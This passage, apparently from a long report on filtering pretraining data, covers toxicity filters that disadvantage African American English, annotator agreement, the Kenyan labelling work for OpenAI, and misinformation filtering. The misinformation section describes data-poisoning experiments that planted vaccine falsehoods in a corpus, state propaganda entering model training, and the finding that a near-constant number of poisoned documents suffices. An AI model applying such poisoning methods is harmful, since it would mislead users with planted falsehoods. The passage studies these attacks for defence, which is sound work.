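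One method, which steers the model away from toxicity as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority, such as gay people or Muslims. Xu and colleagues also varied the strength of another method. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With this second method at its strongest setting, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American English.

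Human readers also noticed that the altered models were more likely to wander off topic when a prompt was in African American English. But none of the four methods filters pretraining text. The closest one trains a finished model further on non-toxic comments, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about pretraining filters.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and three more on filtered versions that excluded pages Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These versions kept 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the pages, respectively.

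Filtering made the models worse at predicting text about every group, but the damage was greatest for marginalised groups and increased with stricter filtering. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses about equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Afterwards, it did worse on actresses than on actors. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans was originally the easiest to predict, but its loss increased the most. Filtering therefore created new disadvantages, and it widened an existing gap for African American English.

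Welbl and colleagues also found signs that Perspective was responsible. They had the most strictly filtered model continue a set of prompts, then scored the continuations with Perspective. Of those that scored above 0.5, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". Human readers considered far fewer of the high-scoring texts toxic than the scores implied.

These thresholds are stricter than the 0.3 to 0.9 that Longpre and colleagues tested, so a typical filter would probably do less damage. On the other hand, loss can hide a serious bias. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that check a model's output. If such a filter lets through at least a share *ε* of texts that are *n* tokens long, then

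increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(*ε*) / *n*

If a filter blocked 99 per cent of all 100-token passages about actresses, the system would hardly ever produce such a passage, yet the loss on those passages would rise by at most 0.046, which is easy to overlook. A small change in loss is therefore weak evidence that a filter has treated a group fairly.

### Can developers make up for the losses?

Defenders of filtering can reply that these losses are a tiny share of the corpus. By Deas and colleagues' count, the C4 list removed about 166,000 of the 447,000 pages that the dialect model labelled as African American English. That is 37 per cent of the pages with this label but only 0.04 per cent of the corpus.

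Models can also tolerate much larger losses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, used a deliberately broad word filter that flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text. The researchers replaced the flagged text with other text from the same corpus, and their models all did about equally well on general tests. But those tests are unlikely to reveal a weakness with one dialect, and the study did not compare groups of people. A loss too small to affect a model's average score can still remove much of what the model could have learned about a small group.

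Developers could replace the missing text. Gururangan and colleagues recommend deliberately collecting writing from people whom the usual sources leave out. 166,000 pages is not many by pretraining standards, but good ones are hard to find. When Deas and colleagues tested filters on African American English, most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or song lyrics. But such transcripts are rare online, and the collection used in the test has only about 12,000 short passages. The researchers suspect that the choice of sources affects the dialect's share of a corpus more than filtering does.

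Loosening the filter would bring back a lot of poor material. The native speakers thought that about half of the C4 texts in which they found features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The word list had also removed many texts that the native speakers considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to imitate, although they rarely agreed on which ones.

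Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless pages in mainstream English and 8 per cent in African American English. The developer could raise the threshold for African American English until the two rates match, though more abusive pages in that dialect would then get through. *Apertus* similarly removes the top-scoring 5 per cent in each language.

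Programs identify languages fairly reliably, but dialects are much harder to identify. If the dialect model is wrong about more than half of the pages it labels as African American English, most of the pages that get the more lenient threshold will be in another kind of English. Thresholds based on who wrote a page would require data about the writers, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that collecting it at scale would amount to invasive surveillance.

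Better filters may remove less writing by mistake. Welbl and colleagues think less biased classifiers could weaken the trade-off between removing toxicity and serving every group. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes that filters tend to discard unusual text along with bad text, and reports a method that discards less of the unusual text. The unusual text in the paper's test was computer code, so the method still needs testing on dialects.

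A word list has no threshold to adjust, but people can edit it. BigScience's edited lists contain no words for sexual orientation, so they would keep most reports about same-sex marriage. They would also keep attacks on gay people that avoid sexual language.

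## Can human judgments serve as the standard, and what does the work cost?

When researchers report that a filter has an F1 of 0.83, or that it removes harmless text, they are comparing its output with human labels. These labels are a sound standard only if people mostly agree about the same text, and often they don't. Detailed written rules make people much more consistent, but someone still has to decide what the rules should be. Labeling can also harm the people who do it, because they may spend whole shifts reading about abuse and violence.

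### How a text gets its label

A developer starts by writing guidelines that define each label, explain how to choose between labels and give examples. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines. The annotators then practise on texts whose correct labels the developer has already decided. Some developers also mix test questions into the real work to catch annotators who have stopped reading carefully.

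Two or more people usually label each text separately. If they disagree, the developer can take a majority vote or ask an expert to decide (adjudication). Voting removes many careless mistakes. If three people each get 15 per cent of texts wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority gets only about 6 per cent wrong. But voting can't correct mistakes that all three make because they share a false belief.

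Röttger and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a sign that an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. It is hard to tell which, because annotators normally record only a label, not the rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording both. For example, a developer who changed the rule on quoted slurs could then recheck only the labels that relied on it.

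### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who hand out labels at random will still agree on some texts, and if both call nearly everything harmless, they will agree on most. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are similar measures for larger groups. Mendu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha.

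The two interns in the June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues agreed on 85 per cent of their 500 keep-or-remove decisions, with a kappa of 0.46. Rearranging the formula gives the agreement expected by chance:

*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.85 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.72

Chance agreement is this high because both interns kept most sentences. If they removed equal shares, each removed about one sentence in six, since (1/6)² + (5/6)² = 0.72. They would then have agreed to keep about 379 sentences and to remove about 46, and disagreed on about 75. When one intern removed a sentence, the other would have agreed only about 55 per cent of the time.

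The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas, depending on how much people remove.

| Share each person removes | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if they agree on 85% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.64 |
| 17% | 72% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.17 |

Raw agreement is a poor guide when a harm is rare. Two people who each label 4 per cent of pages as toxic could agree on 95 per cent of all pages and still have a kappa of only 0.35.

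The amount of text removed also depends on how a developer settles disagreements. On the estimate above, a developer would remove about 9 per cent of the sample if both interns had to agree to remove a sentence, and about 24 per cent if one intern's decision were enough.

Disagreement between people also limits how precisely anyone can grade a filter. If one intern's decisions counted as the truth, the other's F1 would be about 0.55. A filter that scored 0.55 against each intern would match them as well as they matched each other. A filter that scored much higher against one intern might just have learned that person's preferences. People would probably agree more on ordinary pages than on the audit's deliberately difficult sample.

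### Why people disagree

Labelling rules sometimes don't cover a case. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, Perrigo (2023) describes an example from March 2022. An employee of Sama, an outsourcing company, was labelling text for OpenAI in Kenya when she came to an explicit story that began with a rape and later described the victim as joining in. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document TIME saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

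The question was what OpenAI wanted the label to mean, so more votes would not have settled it. The answer might not matter for a filter that removes all explicit sexual text, but it would determine whether the story passes a filter that removes only sexual violence.

In other cases people lack information about the writer. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators' toxicity labels in several widely used datasets were linked to features of African American English. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets offensive when they were in that dialect or by people who identified themselves as African American.

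When the researchers then told annotators which dialect a tweet was in, or drew their attention to the writer's likely race, annotators became significantly less likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Some of the bias therefore came from not knowing the writer's dialect. A short note on the screen reduced the bias but, as Röttger and colleagues point out, did not eliminate it. Developers adding such notes to web pages would also need to identify the dialect correctly, which the model that Deas and colleagues checked often failed to do.

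Annotators' own beliefs also matter. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed contempt for Black people without swearing, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swear words that did not refer to any group. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including an established set that measures racist beliefs by asking about resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

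The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with rating the anti-Black posts as racist. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect link.

| Trait of the annotator | Correlation with rating the posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
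| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in these ratings, a share calculated by squaring the correlation. Race itself made much less difference. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants rated it 3.59.

The pattern was reversed for posts in African American English, which annotators were more likely to rate as toxic if they were more conservative or scored higher on racist beliefs. A developer who happened to recruit many such annotators could end up with a filter that keeps posts expressing contempt for Black people and removes Black people's own writing. Traditionalists also rated swearing as more toxic, which would count against the opioid thread.

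With only fifteen posts, these correlations may partly depend on which posts the researchers chose. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each post. The correlations with racist beliefs and with concern about hate speech went in the same direction as before, but several others were no longer clear. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs. Jigsaw hasn't documented who its labellers are, so outsiders can't tell whether the labellers' attitudes were the reason.

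Participants in both studies gave their personal opinions and had no definition of toxicity to apply. The results show how much attitudes matter when people have no rule to follow.

### One binding rule or many views

Röttger and colleagues argue that a developer should decide in advance what the labels are for. In what they call descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one set of rules, whether or not they agree with it. A dataset that doesn't clearly follow either approach is hard to use, because nobody can tell whether a disagreement is a difference of opinion or a mistake.

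To compare the approaches, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the tweet is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

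Two people following detailed guidelines disagreed about one tweet in 16, compared with about one in four when people gave their own opinions. A short definition did not reduce disagreement. People given one disagreed about much the same tweets as people giving their opinions, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. A developer who gives annotators a one-sentence definition of "toxic" may believe that they are applying a rule when they are giving their own opinions.

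High agreement shows that people applied the guidelines consistently, but the guidelines may still be bad. Twenty annotators could agree almost perfectly while labeling every reclaimed slur as hate. An advantage of written guidelines is that outsiders can read them and object. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes the guidelines may ignore minority views, and that guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. They recommend employing annotators from varied backgrounds even when everyone must follow the same rules.

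In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) take the opposite approach and try to preserve the disagreement. They object to majority voting because it discards the views of smaller groups, including people often targeted by abuse. They cite research in which, on average, more than a third of annotators disagreed with a "toxic" verdict, even after a correction for random mistakes. In the same line of research, a toxicity classifier's chance of scoring a toxic comment above a harmless one fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the calculation included the outvoted annotators.

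Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a customer will enjoy. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The program repeatedly draws a jury that fits the description and averages its members' predicted ratings. The verdict is the median of these averages. The developer can also change the jury to suit the subject, for instance by giving religious people more seats when a comment is about religion.

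The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as juries drawn in proportion to the original dataset, and they changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, against 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone. But the jurors' votes are still predictions, and the method needs a dataset that records who gave each label and some information about that person.

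A pretraining filter needs one binding rule because it must either keep or remove every page. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends one for content moderation. A jury also produces a single decision per page, but the developer specifies who decides instead of what counts as harm. If a jury removed the opioid thread, the developer could report the predicted votes but could not cite a rule the thread had broken.

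Opinions are still useful when a developer is writing the rule. They show which kinds of page people disagree about, and whether the people a page insults judge it differently from everyone else. The developer can then write a clear instruction for those cases and test whether annotators apply it consistently.

### Labelling toxic text in Nairobi

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama is based in San Francisco and marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. It split around three dozen workers in Kenya into three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail.

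Perrigo examined hundreds of pages of documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed much of what they told TIME.

| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and two workers said they had only the option of group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

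Most of the workers were junior labellers with a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 for reading explicit material. Senior staff who checked other people's labels earned the higher rate of $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders' salaries.

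The disputed quota matters for the quality of the labels as well as the workers' welfare. At 250 passages a shift, a worker has just over two minutes for each passage. At 70, the worker has nearly eight. Some passages had well over 1,000 words, which take most adults about four minutes to read. Workers on the higher quota would have had to skim these passages, with no time to check the guidelines.

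All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse in front of a child. Four interviews are too few to show how many of the three dozen workers were harmed, but the accounts are consistent with one another. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could have one-to-one counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content.

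In February 2022, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. It had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot project, and said OpenAI had then sent further instructions that referred to illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Four Sama employees said their managers attributed the cancellation to an earlier TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook.

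The cancellation spared the workers from reading more of this text, but most moved to lower-paid work and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

The labels went into a tool that detects toxic text, which OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. OpenAI also said the work contributed to its efforts to remove toxic data from training sets. It did not describe the filters or say how much text they removed, so the connection to pretraining depends on that statement.

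### Lawsuits, lay-offs and liquidation

In early 2023, Sama stopped moderating content and labelling text, and said it would concentrate on labelling images and video. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that by October of that year, moderators in Nairobi who had worked on TikTok, Meta's platforms and ChatGPT were demanding that technology companies take responsibility for the human toll of the work. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) described AI companies' continuing reliance on underpaid workers in Africa.

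Thirty former moderators of Meta's platforms are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, an average of 120 million each, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative.

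TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Meta ended a large content and data annotation contract with Sama, and Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. Sama told Capital FM that it had tried to keep the work. HapaKenya (2026) suggested, based on the timing, that the lawsuits had something to do with Meta's decision. By November Sama was winding down and selling its assets. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company blamed the lawsuits in a letter to creditors.

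A central question in the dispute is whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that monitors technology companies in Africa, wants compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. According to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026), the organisation argues that the present system leaves workers pursuing a contractor while a larger company benefits from their work. Sama's liquidation strengthens this argument, because workers may find it harder to collect money from a company that no longer operates.

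These cases mostly concern social media moderators, whose work included images and videos of real violence, so they are only indirect evidence about the harm done by reading text for a filter. But AI developers have bought labels through the same kind of contract, and in OpenAI's case from the same contractor, so a ruling against Meta could affect them too.

### Do LLM judges spare people the reading?

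LLM judges have reduced the number of human labels a filter needs. Mendu and colleagues' two experts labelled 491 pages, while GPT-4o labelled 3 million. If two people had read each of the 258,000 pages used to train HarmFormer, with a quota of 250 pages a shift, the work would have taken more than 2,000 shifts, compared with about four for the experts' 491 pages.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the total amount of harmful text that data workers read has fallen. Cheap judges make it practical to build more filters, each of which needs some human labels, and developers tend to send people the pages that are difficult for a judge. People also have to read any harmful documents that a commercial model refuses to label, as happened to Idahl and colleagues.

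The pages that people still have to read can include a higher share of harmful ones. Someone who labels 250 random web pages in a shift, 4 per cent of them harmful, reads 10 harmful pages. Someone who checks 250 pages flagged by a detector with 77 per cent precision reads about 190. A developer could mix flagged pages with harmless ones to lower the number of harmful pages per shift, but would have to pay for more reading.

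Good conditions are affordable when a project needs few labels. At the rate OpenAI paid Sama, putting two labels on each of 10,000 passages would cost about $9,000 with a quota of 250 passages a shift, or $32,000 with a quota of 70. Doubling the hourly rate at the lower quota would bring the cost to about $64,000, which is less than half a per cent of the estimated $15 million for running one of the larger judges on Marin's whole corpus. The pressure to cut pay or raise quotas is much stronger at large volumes, since labelling a million passages just once would cost between $450,000 and $1.6 million at OpenAI's rate.

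Small projects can also supervise annotators closely. Stranisci and colleagues had a senior researcher supervise their two interns throughout and sought approval from an ethics committee. In an outsourced project, a larger budget does not guarantee better pay, because the contractor decides how much reaches the workers. A developer would have to write wages, quotas and counselling into the contract and check that the contractor complies.

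## Can misinformation be filtered out before training?

An annotator with clear guidelines can usually tell whether a page is abusive just by reading it, but checking whether it is true requires comparing it with facts that may not be on the page. Developers can remove sites that regularly publish falsehoods and use programs to search for false claims that someone has already checked. But nobody has shown that a filter can find most of the false claims in a web crawl, and experiments suggest that a small amount of missed text can change a model's answers.

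### Three pages about blood pressure

A wellness site might claim that celery juice cures high blood pressure and that readers can stop taking their tablets. A hospital might repeat this claim in the heading of a web page, then explain why stopping the tablets is dangerous. A health ministry's page from 2014 might advise doctors to start treatment with a drug that the ministry stopped recommending in 2021.

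The wellness page is calm, fluent and full of medical terms, so a toxicity classifier would pass it and a quality classifier might score it highly. The hospital's page uses most of the same vocabulary. The ministry's page was correct when it was written, and nothing in its text shows that the advice has changed.

Satire is also hard to filter, because satirists imitate real news reports. *Phare* (2025), a safety test for language models, drew some of its questions from The Onion and similar French and Spanish sites, which models may have encountered in training. Its developers used language models to grade the answers and gave the graders a note explaining that the material was satirical, which a pretraining filter does not get.

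Text can also mislead while giving the right figures. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on a misleading claim from Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The wording led models to assert that people had been arrested for arson, even when the training text gave a count of 24 instead of the inflated one. A filter that checked only the number would have kept that text.

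Developers can rate the source of a page, check its claims against a knowledge base, or have an LLM judge the page. Each method would probably make different mistakes on the three pages.

| Method | Wellness page | Hospital's rebuttal | Outdated ministry page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the source | Removes it, if someone has rated the site | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Check the claims | Removes it | May remove it, because it repeats the claim | Removes it only if the knowledge base is up to date |
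| Ask an LLM judge | Probably removes it | Probably keeps it | Probably keeps it |

### Rating sources

People rate a source by reading some of its articles, looking at how it supports its claims, and giving the whole site a score. A program then removes every page from sites with low scores. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation, rates news sites this way. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used its ratings to compile lists of 710 misinformation sites and 3,369 reputable ones.

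This method covers a large amount of text with little human work. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest web addresses for state media outlets, then checked the addresses by hand. The resulting 1,183 addresses led them to 118 million articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, an average of about 100,000 per address.

The main error is that the method treats every page on a site alike, even though a state-controlled broadcaster publishes accurate football results and a good newspaper sometimes gets a story wrong. Ratings also change. In 2025, the database that Li, Haider and colleagues used reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled. That change raised the share of American state media pages in English that count as controlled from zero to 58 per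 cent.

A list of blocked sites also misses copies on other sites. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched an open corpus for five-word sequences that also appeared in news coordinated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text, and in up to 24 per cent of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repost this material (Princeton SPIA, 2026), so blocking the original outlets would leave many copies in the corpus. Developers could also search for shared phrases, but this would miss rewritten articles.

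Meanwhile, more reputable sites are barring AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60 per cent of reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, up from 23 per cent in September 2023. The figure for misinformation sites was 9.1 per cent. Between 40 and 50 per cent of reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of misinformation sites. If that crawler obeys, misinformation sites make up about a quarter of the sites it can visit, compared with 17 per cent of all working sites on the two lists.

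In English crawls, state-controlled outlets' share of state media pages also rose, from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the sharp rise since late 2024 to independent outlets opting out. All state media together made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, so an English filter could remove the controlled outlets with little loss of text. But in Uyghur, state media supply 17.8 per cent of pages, and removing the controlled outlets would eliminate about a tenth of the web text in the language.

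### Checking claims against a knowledge base

A knowledge graph is a database of things and the verified links between them, such as a drug and the diseases it treats. A program picks out the claims on a page, for example "celery juice cures high blood pressure", and looks for a matching link in the graph. In the simplest version, it flags any claim without one.

Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues tested a check of this kind in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They first trained models on false medical text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours and planted misinformation in the Pile. In one test, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation,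 and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 per cent.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the altered models did as well as before on standard language tests. A developer who relied on those tests would therefore not have noticed the damage. TechSpot reports that neither changing the prompt nor instruction tuning, a form of post-training, undid the effect.

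The knowledge-graph check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful output, with an F1 of 0.857, which implies a precision of about 80 per cent. That is a good result for screening a chatbot's medical answers, as the researchers did, but the check would be much less useful on a web crawl. If half of the test passages were harmful, it wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the harmless ones. With the same error rates on a collection of medical pages where 0.5 per cent were harmful, only about 2 per cent of the pages it flagged would be harmful.

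A knowledge graph must be kept current, or the check will flag new discoveries and pass the ministry's old advice. It also has to cover the subject. Medical researchers have spent years building databases of drugs and diseases, but no comparable database could settle most political claims.

*Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) describes a looser check that uses written evidence instead of a graph. A program collects reliable text about a topic and gives it to a language model, then measures how improbable each claim is according to the model. In the false claim that 5G transmits COVID-19, the model assigned the word "COVID-19" a probability of only 0.0002. But a true and unexpected discovery would also appear improbable, and a falsehood that appeared in the evidence would not.

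### Asking an LLM judge

An LLM judge handles the hospital's rebuttal best of the three methods because it can use the explanation that follows the claim, but it still misses a lot. The GPT-4o prompt from Mendu and colleagues had a precision of 0.80 for ideological harm but a recall of only 0.57, and HarmFormer also did poorly. These results also cover bias and conspiracy theories, so results for misinformation alone could be better or worse.

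The judge's knowledge comes largely from the same web it is supposed to clean. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested early models on 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. Those models are out of date, but the problem remains for any falsehood a judge learned in training. A judge trained mostly on text from before 2021 would probably also approve the ministry's old page.

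Letting the judge search the web would help with outdated advice, but at a much higher cost per page. It would help least with claims that only unreliable sites discuss, a gap in coverage that researchers call a data void. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a false claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mainstream media had not covered it. The organisation asked Mistral Large about the village eight times, with web search, and the wording changed every time. Some answers stated the capture as fact, while others found no evidence for it. A judge this inconsistent might keep a page on one run and remove it on the next.

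### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of possible interference with AI models is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian sites. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own articles, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33 per cent of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network was aimed at AI models more than at human readers. Another NewsGuard report that year found false information in 28 per cent of answers from 11 models asked about known false claims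 (cited in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this explanation. In April 2025 the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, each repeated from several computers in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. All 34 citations came from questions about obscure details, including NewsGuard's own, and none from the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because they could find little else. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

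Thirteen questions are too few to settle the matter, and several groups ran larger tests in 2026. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about data voids.

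| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated them |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Kremlin claims, both well known and obscure | 5% supported them |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported or amplified them |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated them, and 20% (Claude) or 34% (Mistral) presented them as true |
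| Greene and Shapiro | Narratives that the Kremlin promotes | Under 10% agreed with them |

Much of the disagreement comes from which questions researchers ask and what they count as repeating a claim. Chatbots often repeat false claims when researchers look for gaps in coverage, but Greene and Shapiro found that they do so less often for ordinary questions about Ukraine. A person who asks a chatbot about the war is therefore much less likely to get a Pravda falsehood than NewsGuard's figure suggests.

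Data voids do not fully explain why assistants cite sources that hostile states own or influence. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited such sources in 34.6 per cent of Russian answers, 9.8 per cent of English ones and 4 per cent of Latvian ones, most often on well-documented topics. Pravda accounted for only 1 per cent of these citations, and most of the others went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, so the findings are evidence about which sources assistants choose, and data voids could still be the main cause of outright falsehoods.

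### Training or live search

Most of these audits can't show whether a falsehood was in the training data, because the chatbots searched the web as they answered. A link to a Pravda site shows only that the search found it. Removing the site from the next training corpus would not stop a search from finding it.

Blocking sites at the search stage may not be enough either. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But 13 answers agreed with the false claim when Claude had the list, compared with 10 when it didn't. That difference could easily be chance. The list may have failed to reduce agreement because other sites had repeated the claims. GDI still recommends such lists as a partial solution.

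A test without web search comes closer to measuring what models learned in training. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. The models had to answer without external tools (*These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*, 2026). Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers, which may have favoured its own family, although disinformation experts had validated its grading. The test also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, which could teach a model to challenge propaganda in its pretraining data. Il Sole 24 Ore cautions that the low scores do not prove foreign influence on Mistral.

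The strongest evidence that pretraining text matters comes from Waight and colleagues, who continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 model on Chinese state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese questions about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons. A favourable answer is not necessarily false, and the same documents might have less effect if they were scattered through trillions of tokens instead of concentrated. They also found that commercial models gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English, but ordinary Chinese text written under censorship could also cause this difference.

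A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small, roughly fixed number of poisoned documents can affect models of different sizes (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

Falsehoods learned in training are also harder to correct. A search provider can block a page within minutes, whereas a model may keep using a false fact after a correction. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. When the effect on direct questions was largest, the models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, training on the false documents rather than matching true ones raised the share of wrong choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Correcting the fact with truthful text restored the direct answer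 but not the decisions that depended on it. A developer who tests a correction by asking the question again could therefore wrongly think the problem is fixed.

### What fact-checkers can do

The Pravda network published almost 10,000 articles a day in 2024. If each article contained one new claim and a fact-checker could research ten claims a day, keeping up would take about 1,000 people working every day. The real number would be smaller because the network copies its material, so one verdict can cover many articles. Still, one person could rate the network's 150 sites in a few weeks.

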